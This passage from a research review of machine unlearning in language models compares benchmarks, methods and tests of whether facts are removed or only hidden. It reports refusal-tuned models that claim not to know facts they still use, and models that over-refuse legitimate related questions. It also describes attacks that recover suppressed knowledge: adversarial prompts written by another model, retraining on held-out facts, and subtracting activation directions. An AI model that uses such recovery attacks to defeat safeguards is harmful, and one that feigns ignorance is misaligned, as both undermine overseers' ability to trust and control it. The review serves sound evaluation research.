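Dorna and colleagues also tested the measures. They trained 30 models on data containing the forget-set facts and 30 on data without them, then checked how well each measure separated the two groups. A version of the truth ratio, redefined to rise with knowledge, did best, scoring 0.95 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It did much worse when the team tested relearning by training unlearned models on the forgotten facts for one more pass. It scored 0.43 on this test, where 1 would mean that the unlearned models learned the facts no faster than a retain model does. The truth ratio is therefore good at detecting knowledge that nobody has tried to suppress, which is easier than checking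 an unlearned model.

### High scores under attack

Forget quality no longer distinguishes the better methods on TOFU from one another. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) already reported a forget quality of 0.99 on the 1 percent split. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?* (August 2026), Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues applied four unlearning methods to Llama 3.2 3B, then tried to recover the facts with adversarial prompts. A second language model wrote the prompts and revised those that failed. A third scored how much of the reference answer each response revealed, and any score above 0.2 counted as a successful attack.

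| Model | Forget quality, 1% | Forget quality, 5% | Forget quality, 10% | Attack success, 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.965 | 0.942 | 72.8% |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.924 | 0.984 | 74.7% |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.988 | 0.994 | 75.3% |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.466 | 0.581 | 84.3% |
| No unlearning | – | – | – | 87.5% |

Models unlearned with the three methods that scored above 0.91 on forget quality on the 1 percent split still leaked facts in 72.8 to 75.3 percent of adversarial queries. The model unlearned with RMU, which had lower forget quality, leaked them in 84.3 percent. By this measure, unlearning reduced leakage by only 3 to 15 percentage points.

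The exact percentages are less reliable than the general result. They are based on 40 questions about two authors, each attacked in eight ways. One of the researchers checked ten responses by hand and agreed with the automatic judge on seven. Of the other three, two were false answers that the judge had counted as leaks, and one was a real leak just below the threshold.

A bigger gap is that the team did not attack a retain model, which never learned the facts, so nobody knows how often such a model would count as leaking them. A model could guess the featured example, Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti's birthplace of Kuwait City, from his name. Other recovered answers are much harder to guess, such as his winning the Prix Goncourt, a French literary prize, which the AltPO model produced in the wording of the reference answer. If easy guesses explained most of the leaks, the methods should have leaked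 on the same questions, but their leakage scores for the same question and type of attack were only weakly correlated (0.29 at most).

Ordinary questions in seven other languages produced leaks in only 3 percent of the tests. The team measured those leaks by word overlap rather than with the judge, so the two rates are not directly comparable.

### The case against the benchmarks

In *Position*, Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024) argue that such benchmarks are weak measures of progress even without an attacker. They surveyed 72 unlearning papers from 2024 and found that 82 percent evaluated methods with separate forget and retain questions. A method can do well on such a test just by distinguishing the two kinds of question, but real questions often mix them.

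One study joined TOFU questions in pairs, one about a forgotten author and one about a retained author. A retain model, which is trained only on the retained authors, invents an answer to the first and answers the second correctly. A model trained to say "I don't know" tended to refuse both. So did ECO, a method that uses a classifier to detect forget questions and corrupts the prompt, though in some cases it answered both correctly. Both methods had scored well on the retained questions alone. Gradient ascent had scored lower on those questions, but its score stayed stable when they were paired. The usual test, which asks each question separately, can therefore rank methods in the wrong order.

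On WMDP, the test of hazardous knowledge, Thaker and colleagues replaced one wrong option in harmless multiple-choice questions with "SARS-CoV-2", leaving the right answer in place. The original model generally did slightly better with this change, but the accuracy of a model unlearned with RMU fell by 28 percent across all subjects. Unlearning itself therefore made the model fragile, so the drop can't be dismissed on the grounds that all language-model tests are sensitive to wording.

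They also complain that the benchmarks reward methods fitted to the test questions. Every TOFU question or its answer contains the author's full name, except for at least one that has only a surname. A filter that prints a refusal whenever it finds the name of an author to be forgotten therefore blocked every forget question on the two smaller splits and all but one on the largest, without blocking any retained questions. The filter does not change the model's weights, and it would fail if a user described an author without naming them.

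The filter is a less damaging example than it looks because it does not meet TOFU's own standard of matching the retain model. As Thaker and colleagues acknowledge, a retain model answers questions about unknown authors with plausible mistakes, whereas the filter gives a fixed refusal. Their result counts refusals and correct answers, and the truth ratio is undefined for the filter. The paired questions are the stronger argument because the retain model succeeds on them while the unlearned models fail.

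Maini and colleagues wrote that TOFU does not cover every scenario, and they defended its artificial setup as the only way to get a retain model for comparison with little compute. Dorna and colleagues later conceded more, citing the description "weak measures" in their own list of limitations and agreeing that the division into forget and retain questions needs scrutiny. They want to improve the benchmarks rather than abandon them. They test on paraphrased questions because TOFU had reused its training questions, they added the privacy attacks, and they plan to include tests like those of Thaker and colleagues. They also argue that simple measures remain necessary because tests such as relearning require access to the weights, which an outside auditor may not have.

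Newer methods have begun to aim at mixed questions. Cong and colleagues train two small LoRA assistants, one on the forgotten authors together with similar retained ones, and the other on the similar retained authors only. When the model answers, their method, EASE, combines the logits as

$$z = z_{\mathrm{orig}} - \beta^{-} z^{-} + \beta^{+} z^{+}$$

where $z^{-}$ comes from the first assistant and $z^{+}$ from the second. The subtraction removes support for the forgotten facts, and the addition restores what the similar authors need. EASE had the best combined score in five of six main TOFU settings and leaked 22 percent less on mixed questions than the method from *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*. But the correction happens only while the model is answering, so the original weights still contain everything they did before.

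## Unlearning real people: three kinds of target compared

Unlike TOFU's invented authors, famous people appear in pretraining data, often in many documents and alongside much other information that a model should keep. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) built the *RWKU* benchmark around the 200 famous people with the most-viewed Wikipedia pages, including Stephen King.

The benchmark supplies the person's name and a brief description but no training text, partly because giving private text back to the model would risk a second leak. Jin and colleagues instead have the model write about the person and then train it on what it wrote. With gradient ascent on all the weights of Llama 3 8B, the model's own texts produced about as much forgetting as Wikipedia passages did and less damage to its knowledge of related facts.

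The test for forgetting uses 13,131 prompts, built from facts that Llama 3 8B could recall. Some are sentences from Wikipedia with a gap to fill, and some are ordinary questions. More than half are adversarial, such as instructions to play a historian or questions put in French. Another 11,379 prompts cover related facts. After unlearning Stephen King, a model should be unable to name the author of *The Shining* but still able to name the actor who played Jack Torrance in the film.

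Refusal tuning affected answers to questions much more than responses to fill-in-the-blank prompts. When the team trained all the weights, overlap with the right answers about the person fell from 76.4 to 13.4 on questions, but only from 85.9 to 72.7 on fill-in-the-blank prompts. For related facts, it fell from 85.3 to 45.6 on questions and from 95.6 to 86.9 on fill-in-the-blank prompts. The model had learned to refuse questions, including many it should have answered, but could still complete the sentences.

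### Seven methods on the same people

Ye and colleagues compared the main forget losses on RWKU and extended it to RWKU+, which adds measures of side effects. They trained Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B with LoRA to forget one person at a time. Two of their seven methods, gradient ascent and NPO, lower the likelihood of passages about the person. Two teach refusals, by plain SFT or by DPO with the refusal as the preferred answer. The other three teach falsehoods: counterfactual tuning on invented passages, DPO with such passages as the preferred answers, and AltPO.

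*Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Mekala, Dorna and colleagues, 2024) introduces AltPO. The method prompts the model with a question and its true answer, then samples five alternative answers with plausible but different facts. For the invented author Hsiao Yun-Hwa, whose father is a civil engineer and whose mother is unemployed, the replacement parents included a florist and a chef, a dentist and a financial advisor, and an audiologist and a veterinarian. Training combines a DPO loss, with each false answer preferred and the true one rejected, with an SFT loss on retained facts. The method uses false answers that contradict each other because a model trained on only one would repeat it with confidence.

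To compare methods that forget by different amounts, Ye and colleagues divide the accuracy lost on retained facts by the accuracy lost on forgotten ones:

$$\text{Retain Cost} = \frac{\Delta_r}{\Delta_f}$$

On Llama, gradient ascent lowered the score by 0.128 on facts the model should retain and by 0.455 on facts it should forget, a ratio of 0.28. Counterfactual tuning lowered the scores by 0.389 and 0.299, a ratio of 1.30, so it damaged the retained facts more than the ones it was meant to remove.

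| Method | Forget, Llama | Retain, Llama | Cost, Llama | Forget, Mistral | Retain, Mistral | Cost, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.923 | 0.921 | – | 0.799 | 0.825 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 0.468 | 0.793 | 0.28 | 0.263 | 0.584 | 0.45 |
| NPO | 0.351 | 0.731 | 0.33 | 0.454 | 0.650 | 0.51 |
| Refusal tuning | 0.517 | 0.741 | 0.44 | 0.298 | 0.574 | 0.50 |
| DPO, refusals | 0.452 | 0.689 | 0.54 | 0.556 | 0.684 | 0.58 |
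| DPO, false passages | 0.368 | 0.410 | 0.92 | 0.300 | 0.371 | 0.91 |
| Counterfactual tuning | 0.624 | 0.532 | 1.30 | 0.651 | 0.590 | 1.60 |
| AltPO | 0.281 | 0.528 | 0.61 | 0.281 | 0.455 | 0.71 |

The ratio can mislead when methods forget different amounts. If each further bit of forgetting does more damage than the last, a method that forgets more will look worse for that reason alone. The accuracies alone are enough to judge two of the three counterfactual methods. On Llama, NPO forgot more than either counterfactual tuning or DPO with false passages, and also retained far more. AltPO is harder to compare because no other method forgot as much on Llama. On Mistral, gradient ascent forgot slightly more than AltPO and kept 0.584 of the retained facts, against AltPO's 0.455.

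### False answers that contradict each other

Ye and colleagues trace part of this damage to how researchers generate the false passages. If a model writes each passage separately, one may say that Stephen King was born in Beijing and another that he was born in London. Other contradictions appear only when you combine several claims. For example, changing King's father in one passage and his grandfather in another can produce family relationships that can't all be true.

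Searching thousands of passages for such clashes is hard, so the team looked at the gradients instead. For two passages with gradients $g$ and $g'$, they computed the cosine similarity

$$\cos(g, g') = \frac{g \cdot g'}{\lVert g\rVert\,\lVert g'\rVert}$$

which is 1 when both passages push the weights in the same direction, 0 when the pushes are unrelated and −1 when they are opposed.

This small example uses logits in place of weights to show when a contradiction starts to matter. Suppose a model gives King's real birthplace, Portland, a probability of 0.8, and Beijing and London 0.1 each. The gradient for the target Beijing is $(0.8, -0.9, 0.1)$ and for London $(0.8, 0.1, -0.9)$. Their similarity is 0.32, because both lower Portland's probability. Once Portland's probability has fallen to zero and the other two are at 0.5 each, the gradients are $(0, -0.5, 0.5)$ and $(0, 0.5, -0.5)$. Their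 similarity is then −1, because training on either passage raises the probability of one false birthplace and lowers that of the other.

The team measured gradients on Llama after 100 steps of training. Gradients were opposed in fewer than 10 percent of pairs of true passages about a person, compared with nearly half of pairs of false ones.

They then wrote consistent passages in three stages:

1. They extract a profile of the person from a biography, with entries such as date and place of birth, education and family.
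2. A language model replaces the entries with false ones that fit together, so that a birthplace of Beijing goes with China as the country.
3. A language model writes 500 passages from the false profile. A program checks each against the profile by matching text, and the team discards and regenerates any that fail.

The average similarity rose to 0.694 and opposed pairs almost disappeared. The team then trained Llama on mixtures of consistent and unconstrained passages to test whether this helped with unlearning. The last column below shows the Retain Cost, calculated from their results and the original model's accuracies in the main comparison.

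| Share of consistent passages | Forget | Retain | TriviaQA | Retain Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.488 | 0.572 | 0.475 | 0.80 |
| 50% | 0.502 | 0.577 | 0.476 | 0.82 |
| 75% | 0.525 | 0.616 | 0.482 | 0.77 |
| 90% | 0.509 | 0.634 | 0.478 | 0.69 |
| 100% | 0.376 | 0.566 | 0.441 | 0.65 |

Removing every contradiction lowered accuracy on the forgotten facts from 0.488 to 0.376 and hardly changed accuracy on the retained facts. But it also lowered the TriviaQA score from 0.475 to 0.441. A mixture with 90 percent consistent passages brought no such gain in forgetting. Ye and colleagues conclude that even a few contradictions undermine the training.

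That reading seems too strong to me on these numbers alone.

Training on the 90 percent mixture caused no more forgetting than training on the unconstrained passages, but it preserved more of the retained facts, and its Retain Cost was almost as low as the fully consistent set's. The team used one random seed, so some of the jump between 90 and 100 percent may be noise. NPO still did better than the fully consistent set in the main comparison, with slightly more forgetting and a retention score of 0.731.

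AltPO also fits poorly with the explanation that contradictions cause the damage. Its five answers contradict each other by design, yet it had the lowest Retain Cost of the three counterfactual methods. Contradictions probably cause some of the damage, but not most of it.

### False statements about everything else

The second side effect is that a model trained on falsehoods about one person may state more falsehoods about other things. Ye and colleagues measured this with HaluEval, a collection of general questions and answers in which people have marked the false statements. They define

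$$\text{Hallucination Cost} = \frac{\Delta_R}{\Delta_f}$$

where $\Delta_R$ is the fall in the share of responses without hallucinations. For AltPO on Llama, that share fell by 0.254 and accuracy on forgotten facts by 0.643, a cost of 0.40. A negative cost means that the share rose.

| Method | Share without hallucinations, Llama | Cost, Llama | Share without hallucinations, Mistral | Cost, Mistral |
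|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.708 | – | 0.819 | – |
| Gradient ascent | 0.657 | 0.11 | 0.772 | 0.09 |
| NPO | 0.662 | 0.08 | 0.795 | 0.07 |
| Refusal tuning | 0.851 | −0.35 | 0.764 | 0.11 |
| DPO, refusals | 0.918 | −0.44 | 0.715 | 0.43 |
| DPO, false passages | 0.449 | 0.47 | 0.335 | 0.97 |
| Counterfactual tuning | 0.382 | 1.09 | 0.706 | 0.77 |
| AltPO | 0.454 | 0.40 | 0.566 | 0.49 |

Two of the Llama costs here differ from the published ones. Ye and colleagues report 1.235 for counterfactual tuning and 0.499 for DPO with false passages, but the costs calculated from their accuracies are 1.09 and 0.47. The ranking stays the same.

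On Llama, counterfactual tuning raised the hallucination rate from 29 to 62 percent, and AltPO raised it to 55 percent. Jin and colleagues had earlier seen a similar effect in DPO models trained to prefer fabricated descriptions. Those models' TriviaQA score dropped from 53.5 to 25.8, while gradient ascent left it at 52.5. They attributed the drop to rewarding the model for making things up.

It is less clear that the models learned a general habit of fabrication. Ye and colleagues define the effect as a higher probability of departing from the true answer on unrelated questions, and a model that had only lost the true answer would also meet that definition. Interference between similar facts, as in Kaplan's experiments, could cause part of the increase. The result is equally bad for users, but fabrication and forgetting would need different remedies.

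Refusal tuning raised the share of Llama's responses without hallucinations from 0.708 to 0.851, but Ye and colleagues suspect that the gain comes only from the model refusing more often. Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and 30 falsely, and training makes it refuse half of each. Its false answers drop from 30 to 15, so 85 percent of its responses contain no false statement, but its correct answers also drop from 70 to 35. On Mistral, both refusal methods lowered the share of responses without hallucinations.

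### Refusing too much

How far refusals spread depends heavily on the training data. In *RULE*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B on refusals with SFT and then used reinforcement learning. They rewarded refusals on questions about the target and real answers on near misses, which were the same questions with a different name, such as J.K. Rowling instead of Stephen King. The score on RWKU's forget prompts fell from 76.9 to 27.7, and the score on related facts fell from 87.6 to 73.7. When they replaced the near misses with unrelated questions about other targets, the score on related facts fell to 23.6.

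*Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) reports a much smaller problem after training a model to answer "No idea". Of 4,000 responses to questions close to the forgotten topics, 4.2 percent were refusals or repeated fragments of a refusal. The rate ranged from 0.5 percent for questions about space missions to 9.0 percent for questions on topics close to the Cod Wars, the fishing disputes between Britain and Iceland.

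A refusal can also conceal knowledge that the model still uses. *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope* (2025) compared twelve methods on WMDP and found that refusal-based methods reduced accuracy on multiple-choice questions less than the others did. In *Unlearners Can Lie*, Gu, Du and colleagues (2026) also found that a refusal-tuned model often said it didn't know but still picked many correct options. They count a refusal as honest only if the model really lacks the knowledge and refuses again when the user repeats the question. None of the nine existing methods they tested met their full standard.

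### The case for false answers

Proponents of counterfactual targets focus on what a model should output after unlearning. Methods that lower the likelihood of the original answer don't specify what should replace it. When asked what the author Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father does, one of Mekala's NPO models produced a string of broken words and slashes. The AltPO model answered that he was a well-known actor, which is closer to what a model that had never learned about Hsiao might output.

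Mekala and colleagues had a language model judge whether answers about the forgotten authors were sensible and consistent with the question. On the 10 percent split of TOFU with Llama 2 7B, 86 percent of AltPO's answers passed, against 65 percent for DPO with refusals and 20 percent for NPO. Forget quality was 0.74 for AltPO and 0.68 for NPO, so AltPO improves on NPO mostly by giving more sensible answers.

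In their variations, SFT on the false answers alone left forget quality at about $2 \times 10^{-15}$, so the model had barely forgotten anything by that measure. Training also has to make the true answer less likely. Forget quality also varied with the number of false answers. It was 0.06 with one, 0.74 with five and 0.25 with ten.

*CiPO* (Li, Chen and Ding, 2026) addresses unlearning in reasoning models, which can state a fact in their written reasoning and then refuse in the answer. The original model generates a false answer and then writes reasoning that leads to it. After some SFT on these examples, the method repeatedly samples the model's current responses and trains it to prefer the false reasoning and answer to its own. The loss also includes SFT on the false examples and on retained ones. Because the rejected responses are sampled anew each round, training keeps targeting whatever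 the model still reveals. As with AltPO, the SFT stage alone produced almost no forgetting.

Li and colleagues tested this on 260 questions about real people that an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model answered reliably. They split the questions equally into a forget set and a retain set. A language model judged the answers and scored how much of each forgotten fact appeared in the reasoning.

| Method | Forgotten facts, accuracy | Leak in reasoning | Retained facts, accuracy |
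|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.800 | 0.795 | 0.791 |
| NPO | 0.372 | no reasoning left | 0.230 |
| Refusal in the answer only | 0.054 | 0.635 | 0.104 |
| Reasoning that ends in a refusal | 0.550 | 0.526 | 0.496 |
| CiPO | 0.318 | 0.445 | 0.815 |

CiPO has by far the best balance here, but its training loss included the test's retained questions, which may be why it beat the original model on them. The team split the data by question rather than by person, so the test is weak evidence of whether a model can keep one person's facts while losing another's.

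Li and colleagues also ran CiPO on *R-TOFU* (2025), a version of TOFU with written-out reasoning, where it left MMLU scores almost unchanged. The refusal and NPO models scored zero on a mathematics test and close to chance on MMLU. Those scores nearly match the ones reported for a published starting model that Li and colleagues rejected as broken before any unlearning. They say they used their own working model throughout, but the similarity calls for caution in attributing the low scores to refusals.

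### Choosing among the three

Gu and colleagues think invented substitutes mislead users more than an admission of ignorance does. One of their examples is Vioxx, a painkiller that its maker withdrew because of heart risks. When asked about it, a model unlearned with NPO produced repeated tokens, and one unlearned with RMU made up a description. The repeated tokens are useless, but they are less likely than the made-up description to mislead someone looking for medical advice.

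The methods also differ in training time and data preparation. In Ye's experiments, training for one person took about 2 minutes with refusal tuning, 8 with gradient ascent, 10 with counterfactual tuning, 11 with AltPO and 15 with NPO. The two DPO variants took half an hour or more. Counterfactual methods also require someone to produce the false material, and keeping it consistent takes more calls to a language model.

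Ye and colleagues argue that over-refusal is easier to repair because a trainer can add ordinary questions with ordinary answers, whereas making a model more truthful usually takes extensive further training. The near-miss questions in *RULE* support the first claim, but nobody in this comparison tested the second. Mekala and colleagues knew that RWKU's DPO models hallucinated about people outside the forget set, so they included a retain loss in AltPO to limit this. RWKU provides no retain data for training, and Ye and colleagues write the objectives of all three kinds of method without a retain loss. If they also ran AltPO without one, their figures show the effect of false targets when training does nothing to preserve other facts, and a fair trial would give every method the same retained examples.

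A company would also have to handle many people at once. When Jin and colleagues made Llama 3 forget between 10 and 50 people, gradient ascent began to ruin the model at 30 people, and neither NPO nor DPO with fabricated text could make it forget the targets while preserving its other knowledge. Refusal tuning stayed stable and did little harm to related facts, so the ranking for one person may not hold for many.

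## Testing whether a fact has left the weights

The scores for unlearning real people are based on the models' answers, but a model that refuses or gives a false answer may still have the true answer in its weights. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) tests for this by having an attacker retrain the unlearned model on some of the forgotten facts, then measuring whether the model recovers the others.

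### Hidden and removed

A fact is hidden if the model stops giving it while the weights still hold it, and removed if the weights no longer hold it. To make this precise, Deeb and Roger ask what would happen if the fact were different. Imagine that the WHO was founded in 1948 in one world and in 1949 in another, and that a developer in each world trains a model and then unlearns the year. If unlearning removed the fact, nobody could tell from the finished weights which world a model came from. With $Y$ for the true answer, $\theta$ for the trained weights and $U$ for the unlearning procedure, the condition is

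$$I(U(\theta),\, Y) = 0$$

The mutual information $I$ measures how much the weights reduce uncertainty about the answer. If two years are equally likely, the uncertainty is one bit. If someone can use the unlearned weights to name the right year 90 percent of the time, the weights carry at least $1 + 0.9\log_2 0.9 + 0.1\log_2 0.1 = 0.53$ bits. Naming it half the time is no better than guessing, so it gives no evidence that anything remains. The definition suits only facts that nobody could work out from general knowledge. Someone who knows what the WHO is can rule out most years in history, but can't rule out 1949 that way.

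Some training targets reveal the answer they are meant to remove. If a trainer uses SFT on every wrong option of a multiple-choice question, the one option missing from the training data is the right one. Gradient ascent can make the true answer so much less likely than the others that its low probability identifies it. A refusal doesn't reveal the answer, because its wording is the same whatever the answer is, but refusal tuning may leave the original fact in the weights.

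### The retraining test

Nobody can compute this mutual information directly for billions of weights. The test instead looks for an attack that recovers the facts:

1. The researchers collect facts that the model knows and that reveal nothing about one another, and divide them into five parts.
2. They unlearn all five parts.
3. They fine-tune the unlearned model on the correct answers in four of the parts.
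4. They ask it about the fifth.

If unlearning trained the model not to output this kind of fact, training on four parts should reverse that, and the facts in the fifth should return. If unlearning removed the facts, retraining cannot bring them back, because learning that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 does not reveal when Pac-Man came out. The attacker can therefore train for a long time without reteaching the facts being tested. Lynch's retraining on sentences from the Harry Potter books could have retaught the facts being tested.

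| Dataset | Facts | Where the model learned them | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years | Dates of major events in the 20th century | Pretraining | Pac-Man came out in 1980 |
| MMLU | Exam questions from many subjects | Pretraining | How much resistance part of a wattmeter should have |
| WMDP-Deduped | Questions about hazardous knowledge | Pretraining | What a Linux security setting restricts |
| Random Birthdays | Invented people and random birth years | SFT | Aidan Li was born in 1965 |

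Each part has 157 questions, so the attacker trains on 628. For MMLU, the parts are groups of subjects that share little information, and five further groups serve as the retain set. Many questions in the original WMDP overlapped. For example, two were about the purpose of the same file in a 2014 Jeep. Filtering out the overlap left 785 of the 3,260 questions on biology and cybersecurity.

Deeb and Roger tested three methods, mainly on Llama 3 8B. Two of them were gradient difference, a likelihood-lowering method from the TOFU experiments, and SFT on incorrect answers, with a separate training sentence for each wrong option.

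The third was RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, which works on internal activations. Let $h_\theta(t)$ be the activation vector for token $t$ at a chosen layer. RMU pushes this vector toward a fixed random vector $u$, scaled by a constant $c$, on the forget set, and holds it near its original value on the retain set:

$$L_{\mathrm{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x \in D_f}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert h_\theta(t) - c\,u\rVert^2 \;+\; \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x \in D_r}\sum_{t\in x}\lVert h_\theta(t) - h_{\mathrm{orig}}(t)\rVert^2$$

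When the text concerns a forgotten subject, later layers then receive something close to noise.

The team used plain sentences for unlearning and multiple-choice questions for retraining and testing, so a method could not pass merely by disrupting one format. For the main results, they set each method's strength so that accuracy on retained questions fell by no more than 5 percent of its original value.

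### How much came back

Before retraining, RMU and gradient difference had lowered accuracy on the forgotten facts substantially, and SFT on incorrect answers had lowered it less. Retraining then brought accuracy close to its original level with all three methods on all three datasets of pretrained facts. Deeb and Roger measure this with

$$\text{Recovery Rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after retraining}}$$

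where both accuracies are for the fifth part. For pretrained facts, the rate was always at least 88 percent, so most of what the methods had suppressed was hidden.

The original model gets the same retraining because practice with the question format can itself raise accuracy. Guo, Wen and colleagues (*Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, 2025) later ran the test on Llama after unlearning with gradient difference. Accuracy on Years was 68.3 percent after retraining, compared with 63.2 percent before any unlearning.

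Even when Deeb and Roger strengthened RMU until accuracy on retained questions fell to 25 percent, retraining still recovered much of the Years dataset. The need to protect other knowledge therefore cannot explain why RMU failed to remove the facts. Computing the loss only on the year, instead of the whole sentence, did not significantly change the results for gradient difference or SFT on incorrect answers.

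### Correcting for guesses

The recovery rate stays well above zero even after complete removal of the fact, because random guessing gives the right answer to about 25 percent of four-option questions.

Here is an example with invented figures. After retraining, the original model answers 65 percent of the questions correctly and the unlearned model 57.2 percent, a recovery rate of 88 percent. If a model knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest, its accuracy is $a = k + (1-k)/4$, and so $k = (a - 0.25)/0.75$. The original model then knows 53.3 percent of the answers and the unlearned model 42.9 percent. The corrected recovery rate is the ratio of the two:

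$$\frac{57.2 - 25}{65 - 25} = 0.805$$

About a fifth of the knowledge failed to return, rather than an eighth. In the same example, a model that had lost every fact would have an uncorrected rate of $25/65$, or 38 percent. The correction has little effect on how we judge methods that fail badly, but a large effect for methods that work.

Even a 25 percent baseline is slightly too low. Deeb and Roger retrained with six learning rates, checked accuracy after each of six passes and kept the best result, which favors lucky guesses. A fairer baseline is the accuracy of a model that never learned the facts but went through the same retraining. They measured this for the invented birthdays and got 31.2 percent at best.

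### Facts installed by fine-tuning

The birthdays gave the opposite result from the pretrained facts. The recovery rate was below 35 percent for gradient difference and for SFT on incorrect answers. Since the original model's accuracy cannot exceed 100 percent, the unlearned models must have scored below 35 percent after retraining, close to the 31.2 percent of the model that was never taught the birthdays. Retraining therefore recovered almost nothing after these two methods, but the recovery rate was still high with RMU.

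Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes that are easy to reverse, as in Jain's counting models. They had only one dataset of this kind, and the result depended on its details. An earlier version accidentally gave a few names more than one birthday, and retraining did recover the information with that version. They corrected the data after a reviewer asked about duplicates.

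Guo and colleagues got more mixed results on the birthdays. On Llama, retraining raised accuracy from 64.9 to 80.2 percent after gradient difference and from 61.7 to 73.8 percent after SFT on incorrect answers. Neither method had unlearned the birthdays well, so this is a weak test of whether unlearning can be reversed. Both worked better on Zephyr 7B, where retraining raised accuracy only from 32.5 to 46.5 percent and from 35.7 to 47.5 percent, respectively, compared with 96.1 percent originally. But plain gradient ascent on Llama lowered accuracy to 23.5 percent, and retraining brought it back to 87.2 percent. Unlearning can therefore hide installed facts too, without removing them, depending on the method and the model.

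Models that handle images as well as text provide more direct evidence of a difference. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, introduce GEMMU, a benchmark that includes real faces and landmarks the models knew from pretraining. For comparison, they fine-tuned the models on facts about invented people and landmarks. When they applied NPO with the same settings to both kinds of fact, performance on the facts learned in fine-tuning collapsed within the first pass through the data, while performance on those learned in pretraining declined much more slowly. The pattern held on average across eight methods, though the gap was smaller.

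They also offer a theoretical reason. Installed facts have a free way back, since restoring the weights from before the fine-tuning removes them without harming anything the model knew then. For a pretrained fact, let $\gamma$ be the required drop in the model's score on it. Under their assumptions, the loss of other knowledge is at least

$$\frac{\mu\gamma^2}{2K^2} - \frac{\varepsilon_0\gamma}{K}$$

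Here $K$ limits how fast the score can fall as the weights move, $\mu$ measures how quickly other knowledge degrades, and $\varepsilon_0$ limits how much a small change could improve that knowledge. When $\varepsilon_0$ is negligible, doubling the required forgetting quadruples the minimum damage. Chew and colleagues acknowledge their strong assumption that every move away from the original weights carries a growing penalty. An unlearning method also may not find the way back that does no damage. Their experiments track answers without a retraining test, so a rapid collapse could still mean that the fact was hidden rather than removed.

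*Probe-Geometry Alignment* gives a smaller piece of evidence from inside a text model. Rupa and Andy (2026) trained a linear probe on Pythia-70M, a very small open model, to distinguish texts it had memorized in pretraining, such as software licenses, from paraphrases. The probe also detected memorized texts that were not in its training data. The researchers then fine-tuned the model until it memorized a new string. On this string, the probe's accuracy was at chance (50 percent) in nearly every layer. The probe therefore mostly failed to detect memorization from fine-tuning, though this result concerns exact strings in a tiny model and may not hold for facts in large ones.

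*PULSE* (2025) points out that TOFU, MUSE and a similar benchmark for image-and-text models test only facts that the models learned through fine-tuning. A method that succeeds on these facts may only have reversed a recent, brief round of SFT, so its score does not show whether it would succeed on facts learned in pretraining. Deeb and Roger recommend testing on pretrained facts as well.

### What the test can miss

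A low recovery rate does not prove removal. If each fact were hidden in a different set of weights, retraining on four parts of the dataset might not recover the facts in the fifth. Deeb and Roger tested a similar case. They fine-tuned a model on invented birthdays with the second half of its layers frozen, so the first half had to store the birthdays. They then froze the first half instead and unlearned some people's birthdays while training the model to keep others. Accuracy was 35 percent on the forgotten birthdays and 82 percent on the retained ones. Retraining raised accuracy on the forgotten birthdays to 83 percent, so the test could detect when facts were hidden for some people but not others. It is unclear how well this result applies to hiding that arises without frozen layers.

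An attacker who stops too early may also miss hidden facts. RepNoise is meant to make later fine-tuning harder by adding noise to a model's internal representations of harmful material. Deeb and Roger had to search a wider range of training settings to overcome it, but they eventually matched the accuracy they got from fine-tuning the original model. Such searches take much more compute than asking the model questions.

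Some models recover little because unlearning has severely damaged them. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that three such models based on Llama 3.1 8B stayed broken after retraining and regained at most 1.2 percentage points on the forget set. In another case, retraining partly repaired a collapsed model without specifically restoring the targeted knowledge. A rise in accuracy may therefore reflect general repair, so evaluators need to consider the model's other abilities when interpreting the recovery rate. In Deeb and Roger's design, however, repair alone would not enable a model to guess the answers, so a large recovery still shows that the weights held them.

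The test also requires facts that cannot be inferred from one another. This is possible for dates but not for an ability such as programming, where practice on some problems helps with the rest. A developer may not need to remove a fact if it is hard enough to extract, but it is difficult to establish how hard extraction is.

### Where unlearning changes the model

If unlearning mostly hides facts, the change may be near the model's output. Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026), in *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, examined where the change occurs using TOFU translated into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish. They taught Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B about TOFU's fictional authors, then unlearned 1 percent of those authors, mainly by using DPO to train the models to refuse. They compared activations before and after unlearning and found that the early and middle layers stayed aligned across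 languages. The main differences were in later layers, which turn the internal representation into words of a particular language.

They then reversed much of the unlearning without retraining. They made another copy of the model unlearn different authors and subtracted the fine-tuned model's activations from its activations. The difference at each layer gave a direction that represents unlearning in general. Subtracting these directions from the first unlearned model's activations while it answered questions recovered 50 percent of the lost knowledge in Qwen and 90 percent in Gemma. Subtracting random directions recovered much less.

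The team tuned the subtraction strength on the forgotten questions, so these figures estimate what a well-informed attacker could extract. Unlearning clearly hid the facts, even though they came from SFT, and gradient ascent and NPO gave the same pattern. The small forget set may help explain the difference from Deeb and Roger's results on birthdays, because the model could learn to suppress 40 answers with little change to its weights.

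Prompts can also bring facts back. In *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Zhang, Qian and colleagues (2025) found that models unlearned with six methods paid less attention to the important words in a question. Adding an instruction to focus on those words restored many of the answers.

A model may retain traces of what it memorized even if it perfectly imitates a model that never learned it. Rupa and Andy trained a tiny model to memorize nine strings, then distilled it toward a teacher that had never stored them. The student almost stopped producing the strings, but a probe could still recognize them as memorized with 92 percent accuracy, compared with at most 66 percent in the teacher. This is weaker evidence than recovering a fact, because the probe detects only that the model once memorized a string, not its content.

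### Methods that do better

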